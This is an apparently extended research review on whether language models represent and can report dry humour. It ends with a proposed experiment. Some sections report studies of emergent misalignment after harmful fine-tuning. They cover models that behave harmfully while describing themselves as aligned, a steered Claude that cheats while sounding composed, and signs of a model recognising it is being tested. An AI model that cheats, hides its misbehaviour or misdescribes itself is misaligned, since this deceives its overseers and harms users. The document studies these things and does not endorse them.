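| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Irreverent parody voice | 9.2% |

For comparison, the researchers steered three of the models with randomly chosen features that had also become more active. Even at the most effective strength for each feature, these produced misaligned replies at most 0.2% of the time on average, while a Gemma 3 feature for an openly harmful persona reached 62%. After harmful legal training, steering Qwen away from exaggerated sarcastic praise reduced misaligned replies from 21% to 5%.

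The first label in the table is misleading because it suggests only informality, which would be harmless by itself. The feature responds to requests for any particular voice, and the words it promotes include "sarcastic", "angrily" and "scathing".

Vetter and colleagues measured how feature activity changed on the test prompts. In Gemma 2, sarcastic praise was among the five features that rose most after each of the three kinds of harmful training. So something related to sarcasm was more active in the misaligned model than in one trained on good advice. Because this comparison is between models, it doesn't show that, within one model, a more sarcastic state before a reply means a more harmful reply.

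### Does the model learn a tone or a character?

All of this training used wrong or harmful answers. To test whether changing a model's tone also changes its other behaviour, researchers should train it on replies that are unusual only in their tone. A blogger did this with swearing in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. The blogger had one model add swear words to another model's answers about Wikipedia topics without changing the facts. Two models then checked the answers for other problems, and the blogger trained Llama-3.1-8B on the roughly 2,000 that were left.

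An automatic judge rated many of the new model's replies as badly misaligned. The blogger read the 75 with the worst ratings and found only ten clearly malicious replies and two merely selfish ones. Most of the rest sounded like somebody who swears a lot. They were gruff or self-interested, and the model often proposed radical left-wing policies when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. A model trained on the original polite answers produced no malicious replies. So training on a mostly harmless style did seem to change the content of the replies, though this was one model and mostly one person's judgement.

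The experiment also exposed the judges' bias against profanity. A bored user got an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault, and the judge gave it 10 out of 100 for alignment. The blogger told a second judge to ignore profanity, but some of the bias remained. Vetter and colleagues counted a coherent reply as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 30. If GPT-4o-mini marks down sarcasm as heavily as the blogger's judge marked down swearing, some of the 9% to 12% in the table may be harmless replies in a disagreeable tone. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also finds that the usual method exaggerates misalignment. With that method, a small Qwen model appeared misaligned even after training on several benign datasets.

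The swearing model may have learned to play a rough character who also swears, or it may have learned only to swear, with its rough opinions following because rough language tends to precede them in ordinary text. The blogger proposes a good test, which is to cut off the new model's replies at the first swear word and have the original model finish them. If the original model's endings are just as rough, training needn't have taught the new model anything beyond the swearing. The same test would work for dry humour. If a plain model continues from "The rain will be fine" without a warning, the missing warning is a consequence of the sentence, and we needn't suppose that the model represented the link in advance.

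Some results support the character explanation. After Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a new identity, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers also restored good behaviour in a misaligned GPT-4o with fewer than 150 examples of secure code. This is easier to explain if bad training had only made one character more prominent than if it had taught the model thousands of separate bad habits.

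But the new character isn't always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow kinds of harmful data. Some of the models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully and still identified as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, some traits that appear together may reflect a general loss of control rather than a single character. Behaviour can also change without a change in manner, as when researchers steered Claude towards "desperate" and it cheated while sounding composed.

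### From sarcasm to dry humour

Most of the links above involve sarcasm or hostility, and dry humour needs neither. Measurements labelled "humorous" mostly cover other kinds of humour. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines a humorous persona as playful, light-hearted or witty, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) mentions jokes, wordplay and a playful tone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) treats humorous and sarcastic as separate traits, but friendly understatement fits neither well, because the paper associates the first with jokes and puns and the second with mockery and cutting remarks.

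The choice of opposite matters too. In *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models with persona vectors to see how they affect short answers and grading, the opposite of humorous is serious. In the toy model from earlier, such a vector would be the overt-joke average minus the average for restrained, serious text:

$$(4,0,0) - (0,3,0) = (4,-3,0)$$

An overt joke scores 16 on this vector, a plain text scores 0, and dry humour, at $(4,3,0)$, scores only 7. A joke with twice as much restraint as that, $(4,6,0)$, scores −2 and so counts as slightly serious. Steering with this vector would also reduce restraint, so any side effects would be those of overt joking, and dry humour might not have them.

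*Open Character Training* (2025) does include dry humour by name. It trains models to have particular characters, each based on a "constitution", a list of first-person statements about how the character behaves. The sarcastic character's list includes "dry humor and deadpan delivery", but also gentle mockery, backhanded remarks and exaggerated answers to obvious questions.

In a forum post, *Context Awareness*, researchers took models with 11 of these characters and trained them further on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then counted severely misaligned replies to general questions. (The post describes the data inconsistently, saying in one place that the harmful training used insecure code.) Qwen2.5-7B gave such replies 7.0% of the time without character training, 4.4% with the humorous character and 5.3% with the sarcastic one.

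The safety benefit probably comes from the character training itself rather than from humour, because all 11 characters lowered the rate, including one that was deliberately misaligned, at 6.0%. Humour and sarcasm differ by about 11 replies in 1,200, which could easily be chance. A nonchalant character, whose manner may be closer to a dry delivery, had no severe replies after the sports training, compared with 3.5% without character training. After the financial training, it did slightly worse than the model without character training, with 4.8% against 4.5%.

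In Llama-3.1-8B, the sarcastic character gave severely misaligned replies 17.2% of the time, while two kind characters gave none in 1,200 replies each. The researchers suggest that sarcasm training teaches a model to write the opposite of the intended meaning, which makes harmful statements easier to produce. This is a guess, and the judge may also have marked replies down for sneering. The same character did no harm in Qwen, so the link between sarcasm and bad behaviour depends on the model. We also can't tell which part of the constitution was responsible. A model trained only on deadpan delivery, without the mockery and backhanded remarks, might have behaved differently.

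## What models can report about their own tone

Suppose a model answers the laptop question with "The rain will be fine", the user asks whether that was a joke, and the model replies "Yes, I was being dry." The report is correct, but the model could have classified the sentence as dry from the conversation, just as it would classify someone else's. So the answer is not yet evidence for the fifth reading, that tone is reportable.

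Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions for a self-report to show introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- That influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
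- The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the state doesn't merely push it into saying a certain word.

A model trained to introduce itself as dry could meet the first condition but fail the second. Lindsey illustrates the fourth condition with a model that says "I am thinking about love" while someone stimulates its neurons for "love". The model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because that is a usual way to answer such a question, and then produced "love" only because the stimulation made it the most likely next word.

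Ordinary conversations are a poor test of whether a model's reports about its tone draw on its hidden states. The text determines those states, so an outsider could in principle work out anything the model reports about them from the text alone. Researchers can instead ask a model to predict the tone of a reply it hasn't written yet, and check whether it does so more accurately than a second model that reads the same prompt. The models that Dong and colleagues tested were far worse than probes at estimating the length of their own replies, a discouraging result for a different attribute. Researchers can also change the hidden states without changing the text, and see whether the report changes.

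Lindsey cites earlier work as showing that models have some ability to identify tendencies they learned in training. For example, a model trained on dry replies that never mention dryness might correctly describe its sense of humour in a new conversation, even with no dry text there to read. But that answer would describe a habit rather than the model's tone at that moment, and training may change a habit without changing the self-description. Some models in the study by Weckauff and colleagues behaved harmfully and still described themselves as aligned.

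### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed the model's hidden states directly by adding a vector for a word such as "dust". To get the vector, Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The test prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector from just before this question to the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something, named the right concept, made the claim before writing the word, and stayed coherent.

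Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Choosing the best settings makes the 20% slightly too high, but luck can't explain much of it because there were no false alarms.

These two rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, the chance that a "yes" is right is still

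$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.03} \approx 87\%$$

If every failure is a denial, the chance that there was an injection after a "no" is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 1} \approx 44\%$$

which is hardly better than not asking.

Several simpler explanations don't fit Lindsey's results. The vectors didn't make the model more likely to say yes in general, since injecting them had no such effect on unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Nor was the model claiming a detection only because the injection made it more likely to talk about dust. When the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Random vectors had to be larger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

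In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. In another, with "amphitheaters", it began a denial, wrote the word partway through, and only then said that something was odd. By analogy, steering could make a model's tone dry while the model denied that anything had changed. Performance also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

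Most of the injected concepts were nouns, but one example comes fairly close to tone. Lindsey made a vector from the difference between text in capitals and ordinary text, and Opus 4.1 described the injection as related to loudness or shouting, which is a way of speaking rather than a topic. This is one hand-picked case, though Lindsey also found that abstract nouns worked best and had the impression that emotional ones worked especially well.

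Researchers could adapt another of Lindsey's experiments to the exchange about the laptop. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked about it in the next turn. The model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the hidden states before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. To test tone, researchers could insert "The rain will be fine" as the model's reply in an otherwise plain conversation and ask whether it was joking. If adding a dryness vector only before the inserted sentence changed the answer from no to yes, the report "I was being dry" would depend on more than the sentence. The vector might instead make any ambiguous remark look like a joke, so the researchers should repeat the test with the same sentence written by the user.

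### The J-space

Concept injection shows that a model's reports sometimes depend on its hidden states, but it doesn't show which part of a hidden state matters. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for that part, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when a shared system broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

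Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ alters the final hidden states at that token and later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and comparing the result with the model's stored vector for each token gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say at some point, not just the next word. For example, after "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

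The J-space is the set of hidden states that can be formed by adding a few of these word vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It consists of a great many narrow cones that together take up little of latent space, and is neither a subspace nor a compact region as defined earlier. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, and its contents are only meaningful in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

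The model's reports depend mostly on this small part. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They represented each item by a vector like Lindsey's and split the vector into its J-space part, which had 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then used each part to replace the chosen item with another, keeping the changes the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space part, compared with 5% when they used the rest. They also repeated Lindsey's test with J-lens vectors, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. This result is less impressive than it sounds beside Lindsey's 20%, because they had started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so it only had to supply the name.

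The researchers have released their code, and *J-Space*, an outside explainer, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. But the main results come from Anthropic's own staff and models.

### Tone without its name

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the passage, such as its tone, register or dialect. The property's name appeared in the J-lens readout at several points in the passage when the model had to name the property, but at few or none when it had to predict the next word. The predicted words suited the passage even when the name was missing.

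Each of these properties was tested on only one passage, and humour was not among them. Still, the result suggests that a model can continue in a tone without representing the tone's name in the form it uses for reports, and that asking about the tone leads it to do so. If a model describes its writing as dry, it may therefore have had no such label until someone asked.

A label that a model produces on request could be accurate, but it could also fail to match what the model is writing. The researchers tested this with the language of a passage. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model reported that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in its language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. If tone works the same way, swapping "dry" for "cheerful" would make a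 model describe itself as cheerful while it continued to write in a dry tone. Its report would depend on an internal state, as Lindsey's second condition requires, but not on the state that produces the tone.

A concept can also appear in the J-space without a matching change in the rest of the hidden state. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the J-lens readout. But the output of a probe for the real programming language, which used only the rest of the hidden state, barely changed. Likewise, an instruction to be dry could put "dry" in the J-space whether or not the reply was dry.

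One experiment provides evidence that the J-space influences register, which is something like tone. The researchers asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a band of layers. The prose stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. The same thing happened when the models described a person waiting by the phone for dreaded news. The experiment doesn't show that a label for the register has this influence, because the method removed the most active directions regardless of what they represented.

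The result closest to a model "knowing what it is getting into" comes from role-play. When the developer's instructions told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a poet, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the readout at the token that opens the model's turn. They didn't when the instructions identified it as Claude. The same words also appeared in long conversations where the Assistant had drifted out of character without being told to. So the model's internal state can indicate, before the first word of a reply, that the reply will depart from its usual character. But these words don't specify how the reply will differ, and the instructions or the earlier conversation had already made the departure obvious.

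The J-lens's vocabulary would also limit a search for dry humour. The lens has one vector per token, so a word that the model splits into several tokens, as it may do with "deadpan", has no vector of its own. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension that covers about 12,700 common words of any length, but it sometimes shows the eventual answer instead of the steps leading to it. The word "dry" would be ambiguous, because if it appeared in the readout after a question about a laptop in the rain, it could easily refer to the laptop.

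### Tools that put hidden states into words

Other methods produce whole sentences about a hidden state. An activation oracle is a language model further trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on tasks far from their training. One target was a model that played Taboo, giving clues to a secret word such as "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

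According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training for activation oracles has three parts: conversations about hidden states, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in which the oracle sees hidden states from web text and predicts the words before or after them. The last part teaches the oracle to recover text. The paper warns that this makes the oracle's answers hard to evaluate, because it can reconstruct the surrounding words and answer from those.

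This is a serious problem for tone. Suppose an oracle receives the hidden state at the end of "The rain will be fine" and correctly answers that the speaker is being dry. It may have recovered the question and the reply from that state and inferred the tone itself, in which case the first model need not have represented dryness at all. A fair control would give an ordinary model as much of the text as the oracle can recover and ask it the same question. Better still, researchers could steer the first model towards dryness while it processes a fixed text, and check whether the oracle's answer changes.

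Natural language autoencoders describe a model's hidden states without using questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into a description, and the reconstructor must rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the pair is scored on how similar the rebuilt state is to the original. The first descriptions are poor, but they become more informative as the score improves, even though the training doesn't reward informativeness directly.

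A good score doesn't guarantee a true description. Gurnee and colleagues point out that because the two models learn together, the reconstructor can adapt to ungrounded statements by the verbalizer. For instance, if the verbalizer writes "a sardonic narrator" whenever the text is about the weather, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild weather-related states from that phrase. The score would then be excellent even though nothing about the state was sardonic.

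True descriptions can also leave things out. If tone makes up 1% of a hidden state's squared length, a description that omits it loses at most about 1% of the reconstruction. So a description that doesn't mention dryness is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

One check is to compare results from tools that work differently. Gurnee and colleagues did this for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. Autoencoder descriptions had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. On all of those and a sample of the rest, a simple J-lens score separated flagged positions from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The tools gave conflicting results in another case, where a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka", but the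 J-lens showed nothing Russian that early. The descriptions may have included a false detail, or the J-lens may have missed a real one. The benchmark couldn't be used to settle this because its correct answers came from the autoencoder study.

### Asking a slightly dry model

Researchers could apply concept injection to dry humour by steering a model slightly towards dryness and asking it to choose its tone from a list such as dry, cheerful, formal, sympathetic and plain. The steering should be too weak for readers to notice. To find that level, researchers would show people pairs of replies, one steered and one not, and ask which is drier. Over 400 judgements, guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 52% would not be evidence that readers had noticed the steering.

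A model that answers before writing anything else has no text of its own to read. If it answers after a few steered sentences, it may detect slight dryness in them that people miss. In that case, an unsteered copy should read the same sentences and choose from the same list, and only the steered model's advantage over the copy would count as evidence.

As in Lindsey's "love" example, a dryness vector may simply make the model more likely to say "dry", and this confusion is the hardest to remove. Putting the options in random order and asking for a letter helps a little, but a control question helps more. Suppose steering raises the share of "dry" answers from 10% to 30% when the model is asked about its own tone. The steered model could then be asked to describe the tone of a train timetable, using the same list. If "dry" rises from 10% to 25% for the timetable, 15 of the 20 points probably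 come from a general preference for the word. Vectors for other tones should also raise the share of their own labels and not of "dry".

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt tells the model that half the trials contain no injection. A prompt asking about dryness could usefully include the same statement, so that "no change" is an ordinary answer.

A negative result would mean little, because Lindsey found that weak injections usually went unreported, and steering too weak for readers to notice may also be too weak for the model to report. A more informative experiment would test a range of strengths and compare the strength at which readers start to detect the dryness with the strength at which the model starts to report it. If the model's threshold were clearly lower, its reports would contain information that readers couldn't get from the text.

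### Would success count as knowing?

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires, and the result of this test would satisfy some of them more than others.

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if a dependable process produced it, so for them the error rates matter most. On this view, a model with Opus 4.1's record would have a fair claim to know its state when it answers yes, but not when it answers no. A critic could reply that the model has only outputs, not beliefs. Someone who attributes beliefs wherever they help to predict behaviour would reject that objection.

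On a functional view, what matters is what the model can use the information for. Gurnee and colleagues use the term access consciousness for information that is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. Choosing "dry" from a list shows that the information is available for one kind of report. To meet the definition, the model would also have to use it for other things, such as deciding that a dry answer is wrong for a frightened user. Otherwise its position would resemble blindsight, a comparison Gurnee and colleagues make. People with this condition can guess above chance where an object is, although they report seeing nothing. A model that continues a dry passage correctly without the label "dry" in its J-space can use the tone in writing but cannot yet report it.

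Higher-order theories of consciousness also require a system to represent its own state as a state it is in, which is much like Lindsey's fourth condition. The model's answers to Lindsey's yes-or-no question are indirect evidence of such a representation, because an urge to say "dust" wouldn't by itself answer the question. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found the representation itself, and Gurnee and colleagues are unsure whether the J-space contains higher-order representations or only more accessible first-order ones.

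Other philosophers would say that only a conscious subject can know anything. Some of them think that consciousness depends on the physical or biological make-up of a brain, in which case no self-report from a language model could settle whether it is conscious. But anyone who accepts the functional view can say that a model knows its tone without deciding whether it is conscious. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) addresses consciousness directly.

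Even on the most generous of these views, a model that can name its tone may not be able to predict how that tone will affect its reply. A steered model might correctly choose "dry" but fail to predict that its answer about the laptop will leave out the warning. The researchers could also test this by asking the model for a prediction before it replies, then comparing the prediction with the reply.

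## How to test for a dry humour region

No published study seems to have isolated dry humour inside a language model. The experiment below is a proposal for doing so, built mostly from parts of published designs. The measurements are mostly standard, but suitable texts and trustworthy labels are hard to get.

### Why dry humour is hard to isolate

To find a direction for a property, researchers need texts with the property and texts without it, but humour has no agreed opposite. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2022) surveys research on programs that rewrite text in another style. Only a few of the humour studies it covers contrasted humorous text with "non-humorous" text, while most used "factual" and "romantic" text. Each contrast would give a different direction. For example, a direction found by comparing funny captions with romantic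 ones would include a lack of tenderness, which has little to do with being funny.

Dry humour isn't a standard category. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2024), in *Systematic Literature Review*, use four styles from a psychological questionnaire: humour that bonds people, humour that helps the speaker cope, aggressive humour and self-mockery. A dry remark could belong to any of them. They also found 39 datasets for humour and sarcasm, 15 of which were labelled automatically from signals such as hashtags and emoticons. Such labels would miss most dry humour, because tagging a remark as a joke spoils the deadpan delivery.

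Satirical headlines may be the closest thing to ready-made data on dry humour. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) describes them as both humorous and dry, and notes that humour often depends on what the speaker leaves unsaid. But these headlines mostly imitate a newspaper, which is only one way of being dry.

Methods that work on ordinary jokes can also fail when the form changes. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) applied an existing humour detector to entries from the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which asks for comically bad opening sentences to imaginary novels. The detector gave them about the same scores as the openings of real novels. A pun detector trained on short jokes failed to recognise entries in the "Vile Puns" category.

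People also disagree about humour. In *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* (2024), one annotator thought a joke about kleptomania put a mental health disorder in a positive light, while another found it playful and companionable. Both recognised it as a joke, but some readers will not recognise "The rain will be fine" as one.

### Can language models judge the jokes?

Many of the experiments on tone relied on language models to write the texts or grade the results. This is risky for humour, because models often judge a joke by its form. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) tested seven models on puns. In the test portion of an existing collection, 171 of the 173 sentences with certain stock patterns, such as "Old … never die, they just …", were puns. The paper therefore introduced a new set in which half the sentences with each pattern had no pun, for example "I used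 to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." On the new set, the share of the models' "pun" verdicts that were correct was 15 to 21 percentage points lower than on the original collection.

They also spoiled 200 puns by replacing the key word. For example, the ending of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" became "to wyvern", "to prolong", "to brag gone" or "to tick". GPT-4o, the best model overall, recognised only 33% of the sound-alike versions as non-puns, and at most 59% of any other kind. All the models did much better on ordinary sentences without puns. The models may have memorised some of the original puns and treated the spoiled versions as if they were the originals, which would still be a flaw in a model used as a judge. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

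How well a model explains one type of joke is also a poor guide to how well it explains another. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) had eight models explain 600 jokes of four types. Their regression implies that the odds of a good explanation were about 3.2 times as high for puns on a word with two meanings as for topical jokes. The odds for topical jokes were only about 6% lower than for other jokes from Reddit, though they conclude that topical jokes were the hardest type. None of the four types was understatement, so these results don't show how well the models would explain a dry joke.

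Models' preferences also differ from people's. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, used records of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same 4,947 rounds twice. They chose the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Choosing the card with the best overall record, without reading the sentence, gives 19%. Pairs of models chose the same card 21% to 45% of the time. Card order also affected the choices, as DeepSeek's model favoured the third card and Grok the last.

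Each round had only one player, so nobody knows how often two people would agree, and 18% may be less bad than it looks. The game also rewards crude jokes, which are far from dry humour. But the agreement between models still matters for any experiment on humour. If three model judges all label a reply dry, they may only share a bias, so their verdicts shouldn't count as independent.

For the dry humour experiment, people should therefore write the texts and judge the humour. Models could still help with simpler checks, such as whether two versions report the same facts. Both human and model judges should see the options in random order.

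### Five versions of one event

Each item in the experiment is a question with five replies. For "Can I leave my laptop out in the rain tonight?", they could be:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | No. The rain will get inside the laptop and it won't start tomorrow. |
| Overt joke | No. The rain will turn the laptop into an expensive sponge by tomorrow. |
| Restrained and serious | Preferably not. The rain may reach the laptop, which might not start tomorrow. |
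| Dry | The rain will be fine. The laptop may take a different view tomorrow. |
| Sarcastic | What a brilliant plan. The rain will do wonders for the laptop tomorrow. |

The interaction contrast requires the first four versions. The fifth is sarcastic because sarcasm is the tone most likely to be mistaken for dry humour. Both can be deadpan and non-literal, but the sarcastic reply mocks the user's plan. If a supposed dry humour direction responds just as strongly to sarcasm, it may only represent non-literal remarks in general.

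All five replies have 13 words, mention the rain, the laptop and tomorrow, and end with a full stop. The shared ending matters if researchers record the hidden state of the last token, because an exclamation mark after every overt joke would identify those jokes by punctuation alone. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* similarly limited length and banned emojis, hashtags, greetings and the names of the tones in its matched events.

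Every version also implies that the laptop is at risk. The dry version would be a better joke if it said only "The rain will be fine", but it would then differ from the others in content as well as tone. The same study had this problem with a version for decision-makers, which often included risks and next steps that weren't in the original event, so the researchers replaced it with a version for peers.

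Small edits provide a further check. *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (2019) analysed satirical headlines that people had made serious by changing as little as possible. Replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan" removed the joke from one headline about bipolar disorder. Similarly, changing "rain" to "laptop" in "The rain will be fine" leaves a sincere but wrong answer. Writers could make similar edits to many of the dry replies. A probe that still classifies an edited reply as dry makes the same mistake as the models that accepted spoiled puns.

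A reasonable dataset would have 400 events, 20 on each of 20 topics, and 2,000 replies in total. One person should write all five versions for an event, so that personal habits of wording largely cancel out when the versions are compared. Each topic should have several writers. Writers should also record the kind of dry joke they used, such as understatement, mock solemnity or deadpan absurdity.

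Readers who don't know the intended labels then rate the replies. Each reader should see only one version of an event, because seeing all five would make the dry one easier to spot. They should rate joking, restraint and mockery separately, then say whether the reply is dry. The separate ratings show whether the dry replies are as jokey as the overt jokes and as restrained as the serious answers. If they aren't, the contrast will partly measure differences in the amount of joking or restraint.

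Existing humour datasets suggest two ways to do this. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020) has 15,095 edited news headlines, each with a funniness score averaged over five judges. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) used pairs of headlines from an online game in which players turn satirical headlines into serious ones. Its evaluation set kept only the 867 of 11,831 pairs in which the satirical version scored above 0.8 for funniness and the serious one below 0.2, although many of the other pairs had no ratings.

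Five readers may be too few for dry humour. If each has a 70% chance of recognising a dry joke, independently of the others, a majority of five will recognise it 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. But their mistakes won't be independent, because some jokes are so deadpan that nearly everyone misses them. Strict filtering would remove those jokes and leave the most obvious ones. It would be better to keep the doubtful replies in a separate group and test whether the results hold for them too.

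Finally, researchers should split the data by topic, for example using 12 topics for fitting, 4 for choosing settings and 4 for the final test. If the laptop question is used for fitting, so are all five replies to it and every other question about electronics.

### The order of the tests

The experiment starts with a probe, because the later steps would have little basis if dryness couldn't be read from the hidden states of finished replies. The probe should separate dry replies from each of the other four versions on unseen topics, and do better than a classifier that uses only word counts. Its classification should also change when a small edit removes the joke. Passing these tests would show that dryness can be read from the hidden states, but a model that represents only joking and restraint could also pass.

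The interaction contrast (dry minus overt minus restrained plus plain) addresses that possibility. Researchers compute it for each event $s$, then average these contrasts $c_s$ over the fitting events and remove whatever lies along the joking and restraint directions, in case dry jokes are merely milder than overt ones. They then scale the result to length 1. This gives an "extra" direction $\hat c$, and the test is whether the contrasts for the held-out events $S$ also point that way:

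$$T = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \hat c \cdot c_s$$

Noise in the fitting events gives no reason for $T$ to be positive on new ones.

The comparison with shuffled labels works better if, in a random half of the held-out events, "dry" is swapped with "overt joke" and "restrained" with "plain". This reverses the sign of $c_s$ for those events and changes nothing else. Repeating the swap thousands of times, with a new random half each time, shows how large $T$ gets by chance. Shuffling all four labels at random would put the large effects of joking and restraint into the contrast, which could make the range of chance results much too wide.

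Differences in wording could still produce a contrast, since a phrase like "take a different view" may be common in dry replies and rare elsewhere. To check, researchers can repeat the calculation with the average of the token vectors before the first layer, where the model hasn't yet combined the words. If the contrast, relative to the effect of joking, is as large there as in later layers, wording is enough to explain it. They should also calculate $T$ separately for each kind of dry joke, since opposite contrasts would cancel out in the average. To avoid relying on a layer where the result appears by chance, they can require it to hold in at least half the layers, as *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* does.

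Next, researchers can count the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that are active on dry replies but mostly inactive on the other four versions, and compare that count with the count under shuffled labels. This step could reveal that the dry replies fall into several groups, or that a promising feature responds only to one turn of phrase. It can't show whether dry humour is more than joking plus restraint, because an SAE may learn a dedicated feature for a common combination.

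Next, researchers ask the model for dry replies, overt jokes and restrained answers, and remove the extra direction while it writes. If the direction is specific to dry humour, only the dry replies should get worse. Removing the joking direction should also worsen the overt jokes, and removing the restraint direction should also worsen the restrained answers. To test steering, researchers can compare adding the joking and restraint vectors with adding those two plus the extra direction, at strengths within the range of ordinary hidden states. They use vectors for sarcasm and formality as controls, and people who don't know which condition produced each reply rate the results.

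The last step is to repeat the measurements before the first word of a reply, using questions that don't request a tone. The main problem is that most chatbots are rarely dry unless asked. If 2% of replies were dry, generating 20 replies to each of 2,000 questions would produce only 800 dry ones. A model judge could screen all 40,000 replies, but it might miss the most deadpan ones. Researchers could instead train a model on a mixture of dry and plain answers without any instruction about tone, although the result would apply only to that model.

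For each question, researchers would measure the model's activation along the joking, restraint and extra directions at the last token before the reply, and use these measurements to predict what share of the 20 replies will be dry. This prediction has to be more accurate than one from a second model given only the question. If it is, swapping the first model's internal state at that token between questions can test whether that state affects the tone.

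### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Probe on new topics | Interaction contrast | Removing the extra direction | Adding joking and restraint vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component specific to dry humour | Works across kinds of dry joke | Larger than with shuffled labels, and similar for every kind | Spoils dry replies but not overt jokes or restrained answers | Less dry than when the extra direction is added too |
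| Joking plus restraint | Works across kinds of dry joke | Within the shuffled range | No more effect than a control direction | Dry replies |
| Several unrelated cues | Works within one kind, poorly on others | Points in a different direction for each kind | Spoils some kinds of dry joke at most | Dry replies of some kinds only |
| No separate variable for tone | No better than word counts | No larger than wording explains | No more effect than a control direction | No consistent change in tone |

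These predictions apply to finished replies and replies in progress. Whether the model sets the tone before writing the first word is a separate question, and any of the first three hypotheses could be true either way.

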